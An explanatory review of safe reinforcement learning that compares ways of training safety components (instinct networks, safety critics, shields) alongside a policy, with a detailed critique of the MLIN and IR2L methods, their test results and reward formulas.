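# Training safety components together with a reinforcement learning policy: meta-learning, its cost and the alternatives

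## Why learning agents need a safety component, and what meta-learning is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and seeing what reward follows. Nobody shows it the correct behaviour, so it has to try many actions that don't work. Bad attempts are harmless in a video game, but Grbic and Risi (2021) point out in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* that a self-driving car trying actions at random would probably kill someone. One answer is to add a second learned component alongside the agent's decision rule, which blocks or replaces dangerous actions while the agent learns. That component needs training too. Some researchers train it together with the agent through meta-learning, a nested procedure that takes a lot of computation, and others look for methods that need less.

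### How an agent learns, and why it needs noise

At every time step the agent observes a state $s$ (its position, say, and the readings of its distance sensors), chooses an action $a$, and receives a number, the reward $r$. The environment then moves to a new state. The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is the policy, written $\pi$, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

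$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights. Policy gradient methods, the most common family, run the current policy for some episodes and then shift the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. This only works if the actions vary, because an agent that always took the same action in the same state could not learn whether a slightly different one was better. The network therefore outputs an average action, and the agent explores by drawing its actual action from a normal distribution around that average, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

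Exploration noise is also the source of danger, even when the underlying policy is good. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) uses a small test world in which an agent starts in the middle of a flat map with four no-go zones and has to reach one of four goals. Each step moves it by at most 0.1 along each axis, and the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, starts at 0.05, half the largest move. Suppose the agent has learned a good route that runs alongside a no-go zone at a distance of 0.05 (this gap is invented, but the other numbers are from the paper). Without noise the agent never enters the zone, but noise pushes it more than one standard deviation toward the zone about 16% of the time, so about one step in six ends inside. Even if the policy steers back to its route after every step, five steps along that edge give a 58% chance of at least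 one constraint violation, meaning a step in a state marked as unsafe.

An untrained agent does worse because its average action is also poor. In the same environment, agents with random starting weights committed an average of 75.9 violations while gathering the data for a single weight update.

A robot that can already walk can fail in a similar way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) added random noise to the actions of a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot. The policy's success rate collapsed even when the noise was rare. They also stress that such failures are often delayed: the robot scuffs a foot with no immediate effect, then several steps later reaches a position it can't recover from. Checking only whether the next state is unsafe would therefore often catch the problem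 too late.

### Constraints, and the trouble with penalties

The standard way to write down "learn the task, but stay safe" is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds cost functions $C_i$, which work like rewards but count harm, and a limit $d_i$ for each of them. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, state the problem like this:

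$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

A limit on the average number of violations can still allow very unsafe episodes. If the limit is one violation per episode, a car may drive cleanly for ninety-nine episodes and spend a hundred steps on the pavement in the hundredth. Kushwaha and Biron contrast this with requiring that the constraint hold at every step, or that the whole run stay safe with at least a given probability. Many algorithms limit the expected cost and guarantee neither. The constraint also applies only to the policy that solves the problem, not to the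 policies the agent tries while learning. This second gap matters more here because those earlier policies are the main worry for a robot that learns on the job.

The simplest way to handle the cost is to subtract it from the reward, multiplied by some weight. But which weight? If it is too small, Grbic and Risi note, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing at all. Their test world shows how both can happen. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and the distance at the start is about 0.64. Suppose the penalty were 0.1 per step in a no-go zone. Cutting through a zone for two steps would cost 0.2, while a detour that adds just one step at a distance of 0.4 would cost 0.4, so the agent would learn to cut through. The penalty they really used was 10. A direct run to the goal costs less than 2 in total, and an agent that never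 leaves the start loses about 12.7 over the 20 steps of an episode. Two steps in a no-go zone cost 20. So a beginner whose attempts hit a zone twice on average would do better to stay where it is, and then it never finds the goal. (In the training run that they plot, the early agents did avoid all four zones, and reached none of the goals. Later ones managed both.)

For one fixed task, an engineer can probably find a penalty weight that works with enough tuning. But the right weight depends on the size of the task's own rewards, so a new task may need a new search, and each search involves training runs in which the agent commits violations. The agent also has to enter the zone before it can learn that entering it is penalized. If the same network holds both the skill and the caution, retraining it on a new task can erase the caution, a risk that Grbic and Risi raise in their 2021 paper.

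### The kinds of safety component

A separate safety component stores information about danger outside the policy's weights, so the policy can be retrained from scratch without losing that information. Four designs are common.

An instinct network outputs its own action and a signal that sets how much of the policy's action gets through. Ideally, the signal lets the policy act freely in open space and gives the instinct network control near a hazard.

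A safety critic is a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future constraint violation after a given action in a given state. Some versions instead predict the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. The critic only outputs a number, so another part of the system has to act on it.

One such part is a recovery policy, a second policy that takes over when the safety critic rates the proposed action too risky. Ju and colleagues object that this approach adds controllers and switching logic, and usually provides no single mechanism to train jointly with the main policy.

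A safety filter, or shield, checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones before the agent executes them. Classical shields involve no learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) start from a written model of the environment and compute the probability that each action in each state leads to an unsafe state, assuming the agent then behaves as safely as it can. The user sets a threshold for this probability (0.05 in their sample code). A pre-shield removes all actions above the threshold before the agent chooses. If every available action is above it, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces a choice above the threshold with a fallback such as braking.

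This gives a guarantee to the extent that the model is correct. But somebody has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer say can take considerable effort and expertise that many practitioners lack. Learned components are for cases where nobody can write it. They give up the guarantee and bring two problems. First, a network can only learn to recognize danger from examples of it, so some agent has to commit violations. Second, the component can easily learn to be too cautious. If it blocks everything, no violations occur, but the policy learns nothing. Grbic and Risi treat the balance between safety and learning as a central difficulty of their method.

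### Meta-learning: a loop inside a loop

Ideally, then, the safety component would be tuned to the learning process it has to protect. Meta-learning offers a way to do this because it treats a whole course of learning as a single training example.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains meta-learning with the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, so the robot has to learn something in each new home, and learning from scratch there would be slow and possibly dangerous. Its makers can let it practise in many training kitchens first. In the inner loop, the robot learns within one kitchen by trying things, collecting data and adapting its policy. The outer loop runs over all the kitchens and uses the inner loop's results to change what the inner loop starts from or works with, so that the next round of learning goes better.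 Each kitchen is called a task and is drawn from a distribution of tasks. The makers hope the robot will then adapt quickly to a new kitchen from the same distribution.

The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Here the outer loop learns just one thing, the starting weights $\theta$. Write $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ for the loss on task $i$, which in reinforcement learning is minus the expected total reward. The inner loop takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on that task:

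$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then looks for the starting weights that give the lowest loss after that step, summed over tasks:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')=\min_\theta\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)$$

In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of tasks. For each task, it runs the policy with weights $\theta$ for a few episodes, uses them to compute $\theta_i'$, and runs the new policy for some more episodes to measure its performance. Then it moves $\theta$ in the direction that would have made the new policies better. The algorithm needs the second set of episodes because a policy gradient is computed from data collected with the policy it will improve.

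The exact gradient for the outer loop needs second derivatives, and the reason is visible in the formula: there is already a gradient inside the objective. Shift the starting weights a little, and the weights after the inner step shift too, though by a different amount. The inner step follows the slope of the loss, and the slope at the new starting point isn't the same as at the old one. To work out how far the end point moves, one has to know how the slope changes from place to place, and that is what a second derivative measures. By the chain rule, the contribution of task $i$ is

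$$\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_i$ is the table of all second derivatives. For a network with $n$ weights the table has $n^2$ entries. The small policy that Finn and colleagues used for navigation on a flat map has about 10,600 weights, which would make over 100 million entries. Nobody writes the table out, because software can compute its product with a vector directly, but that still takes an extra backward pass through the network.

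Meta-learning does not by itself make learning safe. MAML's objective scores the policy after the update and leaves out the episodes the agent used to explore. Beck and colleagues point out that an unscored exploration period encourages risk-taking. They also give the example of an agent that has to learn which things in a kitchen are hot. With a policy gradient in its inner loop, it may touch the stove several times before it learns to stop. To learn safely, a meta-learner therefore needs an outer loop that counts the harm done during the inner loop. Grbic and Risi's 2020 system does this by including the penalties from exploration in the score that the outer loop optimizes.

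Beck and colleagues say that meta-learning takes significantly more data than ordinary learning, and that the result may generalise less well to tasks unlike the training ones. They think it is worthwhile when an agent has to adapt often, or when exploring on the real task is too costly or dangerous, provided the meta-learning can be done beforehand in simulation, in a laboratory or under supervision.

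### Three orders of training

Suppose an engineer has an untrained policy and an untrained safety component, and the agent has to stay safe while it learns the target task. The systems built since 2020 differ mostly in what they train and when they train it.

Full meta-learning trains the safety component and the policy together, using an outer loop. In Grbic and Risi's 2020 system, the policy learns each task in the inner loop while the safety component, called the instinct network, stays fixed. The outer loop changes the instinct network and the policy's starting weights together, using an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no second derivatives. The two parts can fit each other closely because every candidate pair is scored only after the policy has learned with it. This scoring also takes a lot of computation, since testing each small change to the instinct network requires several complete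 rounds of reinforcement learning. The safety violations occur in the training tasks, before the target task begins.

Joint training in a single loop does not use a distribution of tasks. Ju and colleagues let the robot walk with the filter switched on, label each state by whether a fall followed soon after, update the safety critic on those labels, update the policy, and repeat. This requires few resources beyond those needed for ordinary reinforcement learning, and the critic is always trained on fresh data from the policy it evaluates. But the critic starts untrained, so the early falls happen on the same task that the policy is learning. Those falls matter little in a simulator, where Ju and colleagues did all their training, but they would be a serious problem on a real robot.

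Sequential pre-training trains the safety component before the policy it will protect. In Grbic and Risi's 2021 method, a helper policy first learns a task without hazards. Its weights are then frozen, hazards are added, and the instinct network learns to keep the helper safe in a setting where mistakes are acceptable. A new policy with random weights then starts on the target task, protected by the trained instinct network. The method needs no outer loop and only one training task. However, it assumes that hazards look the same to the agent's sensors in every task, and the instinct network must handle an untrained policy whose behaviour it never encountered in training. Grbic and Risi had introduced the nested version a year earlier, but they now argued that its computationally demanding outer loop was unnecessary for learning safely.

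## Evolving an instinct network together with the policy

Grbic and Risi based their 2020 nested system, Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN), on an idea from biology. Six-month-old infants already fear spiders and snakes, and rats avoid a compound in carnivore urine without any learning. This caution evolved, and a single animal's experience doesn't change it. Similarly, MLIN's policy learns during an agent's "lifetime", the time the agent spends on one task, while the instinct network changes only from one generation of agents to the next.

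### How the two networks share control

At every step both networks receive the same ten numbers: the agent's two coordinates and the readings of eight range-finders that detect no-go zones. The policy proposes a noisy movement $a_p$. The instinct network outputs a movement of its own, $a_i$, and a suppression signal $s$, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. (In this section $s$ means this signal, not the state.) The agent then executes a mixture:

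$$a = s\odot a_p+(1-s)\odot a_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying separately for each direction. Despite the name, a suppression signal of 1 leaves the policy in full control, while a signal of 0 gives the instinct network control.

Suppose there is a no-go zone to the agent's right and the policy proposes $(0.08,\,0)$, a long step straight toward it. The instinct network outputs $s=(0.25,\,0.5)$ and its own movement $(-0.06,\,0.04)$. The horizontal movement is then $0.25\times0.08+0.75\times(-0.06)=-0.025$, and the vertical movement is $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.04=0.02$. The agent therefore executes $(-0.025,\,0.02)$, which moves it slightly up and away from the zone.

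The signal also scales the exploration noise, because the noise is part of the policy's proposal and the instinct network adds none of its own. In the earlier example, the agent walking beside a zone had a 16% risk of stepping inside. A signal of 0.5 halves the noise and lowers the risk to about 2%, even if the instinct network's own movement is zero. In open space the signal can stay close to 1, so the agent keeps the noise it needs for learning. The policy alone can't vary its noise by location, because its $\sigma$ is one number for each direction and applies everywhere on the map.

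Strong suppression makes it harder for the policy to learn. When the signal is 0, the policy's proposals have no effect on what happens, so it can't learn from them which movements are good.

### The two loops

The outer loop is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. Each of MLIN's 480 candidates consists of starting weights for the policy, the noise level $\sigma$, weights for the instinct network, and a learning rate. The layer sizes imply that each candidate has over 30,000 weights, about a third of them in the instinct network.

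The inner loop tests one candidate on four tasks, which differ only in where the goal is:

1. The agent starts in the centre with the candidate's weights and runs episodes of at most 20 steps until it has collected 2,000 steps. Each step in a no-go zone adds a penalty of 10 to a running total.
2. The algorithm updates the policy's weights with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far an update can move the policy. The instinct network doesn't change. PPO treats the policy's own proposal as the action taken, although the agent really executed the mixture.
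3. The updated policy runs one more episode without noise. The reward from this episode, minus the penalties collected during exploration, is the candidate's score for that goal.
4. The algorithm throws away what the policy has learned, restores the starting weights and goes on to the next goal.

The four scores together make up the candidate's fitness. The best 48 candidates become parents. Their copies receive small random changes drawn from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation starts at 0.01 and gradually falls to 0.001. One copy of the best candidate enters the next generation unchanged. Each generation takes nearly four million steps in the simulated world.

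The fitness rule weighs safety very heavily. Between running straight to the goal and never leaving the centre, the difference in reward is about 11, and a single violation costs 10. One bad step among 2,000 exploratory ones therefore wipes out almost everything a candidate gains by finding the goal. The distance to the goal during exploration doesn't count at all, so a candidate may wander as much as it likes, provided it stays out of the zones and learns something from the trip. (The printed pseudocode doesn't reset the violation total between goals, which would make violations on the first goal count four times. That may be a slip in the pseudocode only.)

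### Why the learned weights are thrown away

MLIN extends the method of *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018), which explains why it can help to discard what the policy has learned. The Baldwin effect is a century-old idea that learning can steer evolution even if parents don't pass on what they learned. Individuals that learn a useful skill quickly leave more descendants, so over many generations the population fills up with fast learners, and parts of the skill may become innate. Under the alternative, Lamarckian inheritance, offspring start from the parent's weights after learning. In MLIN, those weights would be adapted to whichever goal came last, so the offspring would start with a bias toward that goal. Resetting the weights favors starting weights from which all four goals are easy to learn. Baldwinian inheritance isn't better for every problem.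 Fernando and colleagues found that it did better on one family of tasks and Lamarckian inheritance did better on another.

MAML's second derivatives become intractable after a limited number of inner steps, whereas a genetic algorithm needs only the final score of each candidate. The inner loop can therefore be as long as the computing budget allows, and the score can include things with no usable gradient, such as a count of violations. In simple cases, however, MAML needed less data.

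The amount an agent learns in its lifetime also affects how quickly evolution improves the starting weights. Fernando and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Keesing and Stork evolved starting weights for a network that classified handwritten digits. Evolution slowed down when the networks learned too much, because a network that trains for long enough does well from almost any starting point, which leaves few differences in score for selection to act on. It also slowed down when they learned too little, because small improvements in the starting weights no longer affected the score. MLIN's inner loop makes one PPO update per goal, which is near the low end. The inherited weights must therefore already encode most of what the agent needs to find a goal, and the update only has to bring out the right one of four behaviours.

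The reason for a separate instinct network is that an agent can inherit what stays the same across tasks but has to learn what changes. On this map the zones stay in place and the goals move, so it makes sense to inherit caution. But the policy's starting weights are also inherited, and the fitness score is the same whichever network contains the caution. The algorithm therefore doesn't force one network to specialise in avoiding the zones and the other in reaching the goal.

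It can also be hard to tell what a network has inherited from its performance alone. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) nests gradient learning inside a genetic algorithm in much the same way, to train networks to balance a pole on a moving platform. Before any lifetime learning, the evolved networks balanced the pole no better than untrained ones, but their mix of pushes was almost the same as that of a network evolved directly for the task. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), their mix was 0.04 from that network's and 0.41 from the untrained network's.

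### What the navigation test measured

Grbic and Risi tested MLIN on the small map from the earlier examples. The four goals are near the corners, at $(\pm0.45,\,\pm0.45)$, and the agent can't see which one is the current goal, so it has to learn this from the reward alone. An agent that never adapted could at best choose a compromise for all four goals. Sitting in the centre scores −12.7, while always running to the same corner would average about −15 even if there were no zones in the way. A score well above −12.7 therefore suggests that the agent has worked out where the goal is.

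Grbic and Risi compared MLIN with the same meta-learning procedure without an instinct network, and with plain reinforcement learning from random starting weights. Each agent explored, made one PPO update, and then ran without noise. They also tested two variants of the best MLIN agent. One had its instinct network switched off, and the other kept the instinct network but had random policy weights and a new noise level of 0.05.

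| Method | Distance score (0 is best) | Violations while exploring |
|---|---|---|
| MLIN | −3.9 ± 1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.2 |
| Meta-learning without an instinct network | −11.3 ± 10.4 | 0.03 ± 0.16 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | −13.3 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 48.3 |
| MLIN with the instinct network removed | −8.2 ± 0.37 | 8.6 ± 2.0 |
| MLIN with a random policy | −13.7 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 6.6 |

The figures are averages over 20 repetitions. Grbic and Risi describe the test both as about 40 trajectories and as 4,000 steps, but 40 trajectories of 20 steps make only 800 steps. It is therefore unclear how much exploration each violation count covers. The 75.9 violations of plain reinforcement learning could be 2% of all steps or nearly 10%.

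We can learn little about instinct networks from the difference between 0.05 and 75.9, because MLIN's candidates had evolved for many generations on these goals and zones, while the plain agent had a single update from random weights. The plain agent did no better than one that stays in the centre, and an agent with any reasonable amount of preparation would probably have beaten it.

Meta-learning without an instinct network is the informative comparison because it had the same kind of preparation, and it was just as safe. An average of 0.05 violations over 20 repetitions is one violation in total, which is practically no different from an average of 0.03. So severely punishing violations in the outer loop was enough to keep them this low, and adding the instinct network did not reduce them further.

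The instinct network improved learning. MLIN scored −3.9, while the version without it scored −11.3, hardly better than staying in the centre. The large spread in its scores, 10.4, suggests that the average combines two kinds of run. An agent that heads for a wrong corner and stays there scores between −17 and −24, so the results would fit a policy that found the right goal about half the time. The difference from MLIN is about three standard errors if the 20 repetitions are independent, which is fairly solid evidence, although Grbic and Risi don't say whether the repetitions came from several evolutionary runs or from a single evolved agent. In their training curves, averaged over five runs, MLIN also reached a higher fitness when the map had zones, though the simpler version learned faster without zones.

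The noise is a plausible reason for the difference. A policy without an instinct network has one noise level for the whole map. If evolution lowers it far enough to keep the agent out of the zones, the agent explores too little to find the corner with the reward. An instinct network can damp the noise beside a zone and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Grbic and Risi didn't test this explanation. A policy whose noise level varied with its position would have been a good comparison, and it might have done as well as MLIN with a simpler design.

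They halved the policy's output in the baseline, which has no instinct network, because this improved its results and matched the average suppression signal of an untrained instinct network. MLIN's advantage therefore comes on top of the benefit of simple damping. But the comparison partly favours MLIN, because halving the output also halves the agent's top speed, and MLIN's instinct network can make up for this by adding movement of its own. On a straight run to the goal, the baseline loses about 1.4 points from the lower speed, far too little to explain a gap of more than 7.

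Grbic and Risi plotted the instinct network's contribution across the map and found that it added movements everywhere, not only near the zones. These movements became larger as evolution went on and changed direction close to the zones. The agent remained free to explore while the instinct network steered it around the obstacles. This is good for learning, but it makes the final movement depend on both networks almost all the time.

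### The test goals were the training goals

Grbic and Risi describe the agents as adapting to new goals, but the goals are new only in that the policy starts each test without having adapted to any of them. Evolution scored every candidate in every generation on the same four goals, and the paper reports no result for a fifth. The test therefore shows that an evolved agent can work out which of these four goals is the current one while staying safe. It doesn't show that the agent could find a goal at the edge of the map, halfway between two corners.

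The hazard zones also stayed in the same places, and the networks receive the agent's coordinates along with the range-finder readings. An instinct network could therefore score well by learning which parts of the map are hazardous, without using the range-finders. It may have learned to use them, but Grbic and Risi would have needed to move a zone to find out. They state their assumption that the hazardous states are the same for all tasks, but this means the near-zero violation count doesn't show whether the method would work for a robot whose hazards are in a different place each day.

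According to the full paper's abstract, agents learn new targets without colliding with any of the zones. The two-page version, *Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), describes them only as "minimizing collisions". The second wording is accurate, since there was one violation in 20 repetitions.

### Parts that evolve together depend on each other

The last two rows of the table show how each network performs without the other. Without the instinct network, the evolved policy goes from almost no violations to 8.6. This is still far below the 75.9 of an untrained agent, so the policy itself must have evolved to avoid many hazards. With a random policy, the evolved instinct network still allows 33.4 violations, less than half as many as a random policy commits alone. Grbic and Risi conclude that the instinct network can steer a random policy away from hazards by itself,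 but a robot that enters a forbidden area 33 times before its first update isn't learning safely. The distance score, −13.7, is no better than that of plain reinforcement learning.

Part of the increase may come from the noise, because this variant also resets $\sigma$ to 0.05, and the evolved value could have been much lower. The rest arises because the instinct network receives the state but not the policy's proposal, so it always outputs the same correction in a given state. In the example above, the correction turned the proposal $(0.08,\,0)$ into a small move up and away from the zone. If a random policy proposes $(0.08,\,-0.08)$ in the same place, the vertical part becomes $0.5\times(-0.08)+0.5\times0.04=-0.02$, and the agent moves down instead of up. If the safe way round the zone is above it, the correction that worked for the first policy fails for the second. Grbic and Risi (2021)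 give the same explanation, that MLIN's instinct network had "co-evolved to expect" what the policy does around hazards.

A stronger override would avoid the problem, since a suppression signal of 0 makes the policy's proposal irrelevant, but it would also stop the policy from learning near hazards. So the mixing that helps MLIN learn there also ties its instinct network to one particular policy.

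This kind of dependence also makes the search harder. In *Deep Innovation Protection*, Risi and Stanley (2020) evolved game-playing agents made of three networks: one that compresses the image, a memory, and a controller that chooses the action. An improvement in the image network often lowers the score at first, because the controller is still adapted to the old version, and a simple genetic algorithm then discards the improvement. This didn't matter in an easy car-racing game, but the simple algorithm failed in a harder game, where the agent has to dodge fireballs and survive for 750 steps on average. Risi and Stanley solved the harder game by reducing selection pressure on candidates whose image network or memory had recently changed, which gave the controller time to adapt. Their agents then survived for 824 steps on average. Changing all three networks at once worked about as well as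 changing one at a time in the racing game, but much worse in the fireball game.

MLIN has no such protection, so a change to its instinct network can spoil a good policy, and the other way round. Grbic and Risi suspect that MLIN learned more slowly on the map without zones because two networks are difficult to optimize together. The navigation task may be easy enough for this not to matter, as the racing game was. Grbic and Risi named harder environments as the next step for MLIN but didn't report any results from them.

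### The same dependence in systems with safety filters

Policies can also come to depend on a safety component in systems that don't use evolution. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to move through a shared space while a safety filter corrected every action that would have led to a collision. Robots trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was off. One reason is that the filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe movement, so the policy gets no signal that the proposals were bad. The other is that the filter prevents close calls, so the policy gets almost no practice in getting out of them. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided both problems by having the policy learn only from the corrected actions and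 imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. Policies trained this way, which observed only their local surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter.

Such dependence is a problem only if the safety component is later removed. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) acknowledge in *Safety Filtering While Training* that a policy may come to rely on its filter, but they intend to keep the filter on, so the reliance does no harm. They found that a drone controller trained without a filter followed its path badly when they added one afterwards, while a controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats the dependence as an advantage. Its robots use the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid moves that the filter would override.

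*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) seems to contradict all this. It proves that safety and performance can be completely separate. A policy that learns behind a suitable filter, without information about how the filter works, eventually performs as well as the best policy that respects the constraints. The filter must prevent every violation, whatever the policy proposes, and interfere no more than necessary to do so. An engineer can put any policy behind such a filter, including a random one.

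MLIN's instinct network meets neither condition, because it adds its own movement all over the map and lets a random policy into the zones. The proof also shows only that a perfect filter doesn't depend on a particular policy. The policy may still depend on the filter, as the 98% collision rate shows, and in MLIN each network depends on the other.

This is acceptable for a robot that keeps its evolved policy and instinct network together. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to evolve an instinct network once and use it to protect many new policies, each starting from random weights, because that case had 33.4 violations. For this second use, Grbic and Risi (2021) gave the instinct network the policy's proposed action as an additional input, so its correction could depend on that action.

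## Pre-training the instinct network on a single task

Grbic and Risi's 2021 method, instinct-regulated reinforcement learning (IR2L), uses sequential pre-training. It keeps MLIN's two networks but drops the outer loop, although Grbic and Risi never measured how much computation this saves.

### How the training works

Training starts with the helper policy, which learns to drive to a goal on a map without hazards and so does not learn to avoid them.

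Grbic and Risi then freeze the helper and add hazard zones. The helper keeps heading for the goal, often through the zones, and the instinct network learns by PPO to keep it out of them. Only the instinct network explores in this phase, because only its outputs are noisy.

For the target task, the instinct network is frozen and its noise is turned off. A new policy replaces the helper and also learns with PPO, this time with its own exploration noise.

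The instinct network is pre-trained with a helper because a policy with random weights would probably jitter near its starting point, exposing the instinct network to few hazards. The instinct network would also learn little about when not to intervene, because it can only learn that from a policy whose actions are worth letting through.

Freezing the helper also makes the outer loop unnecessary. Because the helper's weights don't change, it acts like a fixed part of the environment, and the instinct network has a standard reinforcement learning problem in which it observes the situation, chooses an override and receives a reward. The instinct network can be scored without waiting for a policy to learn, which was necessary in MLIN.

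The trade-off is that IR2L does not measure during pre-training how well a policy learns under the instinct network's protection. Instead, it rewards the instinct network for leaving the helper in control, in the hope that a network that rarely interferes with a skilled policy will also leave an untrained policy enough freedom to learn.

### Why the instinct network sees the proposed action

IR2L combines the two networks' actions using MLIN's rule, except that the suppression signal, now written $m$, is a single number that applies to both driving and turning. The instinct network therefore can't block forward movement without also suppressing the steering.

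The more important change is that the instinct network also receives the policy's proposed action. Suppose a hazard zone lies just ahead of the agent. The instinct network should step in if the policy proposes to drive forward at 0.08, but not if it proposes to reverse at 0.08. A network that receives only the state has to give the same output in both cases. If it outputs $m=0.1$ and its own action of −0.05, it turns the forward proposal into $0.1\times0.08+0.9\times(-0.05)=-0.037$, which is safe. It turns the reverse proposal into −0.053, which is also safe, but the policy has only a tenth of the control and can learn very little about reversing. A network that also receives the proposal can output $m=0.1$ for the forward movement and $m=1$ for the reverse.

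IR2L's instinct network receives the proposed action with the exploration noise already included, so it can let a harmless random movement through and block a dangerous one in the same place. MLIN's instinct network could only reduce all the noise there.

However, pre-training does little to teach the network to use this extra input. The helper computes its proposal from the observation without adding noise, so the instinct network receives only one proposal in any given state. It does receive different proposals in front of similar hazards, because the goal moves around the map, but the goal sensor readings also differ, and the network could learn to rely on those instead. They would then mislead it on a target task in which the agent is looking for something else. Adding some noise to the helper's proposals would have provided examples of different proposals in the same state.

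A new policy's proposals may also be much larger than the helper's. The policy network's average output stays between −0.1 and 0.1, while its noise starts at $\sigma=0.6$. If the output and the noise are on the same scale, nearly nine in ten of a new policy's first proposals in each direction are larger than any the instinct network received in training. Grbic and Risi don't report a version of IR2L without the extra input, so it's hard to know how much the input contributes to their results.

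### The reward for the instinct network

The instinct network has to keep the agent out of the zones without taking over all the time. Its reward at each step combines both aims in one product:

$$r_{\text{instinct}}=(1-hH)\times m\times r\times D$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is how much closer the agent is to the goal than it was one step earlier. $H$ sets how heavily a step in a hazard zone counts, and $D$ scales the whole reward. After a search over both settings, Grbic and Risi chose $H=100$ and $D=15$.

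The table gives the reward for a few cases, with 0.02 as an invented value for the distance covered in one step.

| Situation | $m$ | $r$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, policy in full control | 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Safe, control shared equally | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Safe, instinct network in full control | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| In a hazard zone, moving toward the goal | 0.5 | 0.02 | −14.85 |
| In a hazard zone, moving away from the goal | 0.5 | −0.02 | +14.85 |
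| In a hazard zone, instinct network in full control | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The first three rows show what keeps the instinct network from being too cautious. A network that always takes over gets no reward, however safe the agent is, so the network does best when it leaves the policy alone in open space.

When the setting $H$ is 1, a hazard step earns no reward. At lower values it still earns some. At $H=100$, one hazard step cancels the reward from 99 equally good safe steps. This holds whether the task's rewards are large or small, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty.

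$D$ multiplies the progress reward and the hazard penalty by the same amount, so it can't shift the balance between safety and progress. Grbic and Risi say that it amplifies the contribution of the progress reward, but it can only change the size of the reward relative to other terms in the training procedure, such as the small bonus that PPO adds for keeping actions varied.

### Two gaps in the printed formula

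The fifth row of the table shows a problem with this reward. If the agent moves away from the goal inside a hazard zone, two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, and the instinct network receives +14.85 for a step that it should have prevented. That is 99 times as much as for a safe step toward the goal under the same shared control. When $H$ is above 1, a collision makes the reward negative only if the agent is moving toward the goal. Grbic and Risi omit this condition, although their definition of progress allows negative values.

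Under the printed formula, an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth in a hazard zone, because the reward also depends on $m$, which the instinct network controls. The network could move the agent forward with $m=0.05$, losing 1.49, and then back by the same distance with $m=0.25$, gaining 7.43. Each round trip would add 5.94 to the reward, about ten times as much as two steps toward the goal in open space.

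The last row shows another gap. A hazard step carries no penalty if the instinct network is in full control ($m=0$), so the formula penalizes the network for letting the policy into a zone but not for driving in by itself. Suppose a zone takes five steps to cross and ten to drive around. A careful detour with $m=0.2$ and half the usual progress earns 0.3 in total. Crossing with $m=0$ earns nothing for five steps but leaves five more in the open, which earn 1.5. The shortcut is no longer worthwhile once $m$ rises above about 0.008, and noise in the instinct network's outputs during training makes it hard to keep $m$ that low. This gap is therefore probably harder to exploit than the other one.

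A fixed penalty for each hazard step, $m\,r\,D-hP$ with a large enough $P$, would close both gaps, because the penalty would no longer depend on which network is in control or which way the agent is moving. However, the penalty would again have to be matched to the size of the task's rewards.

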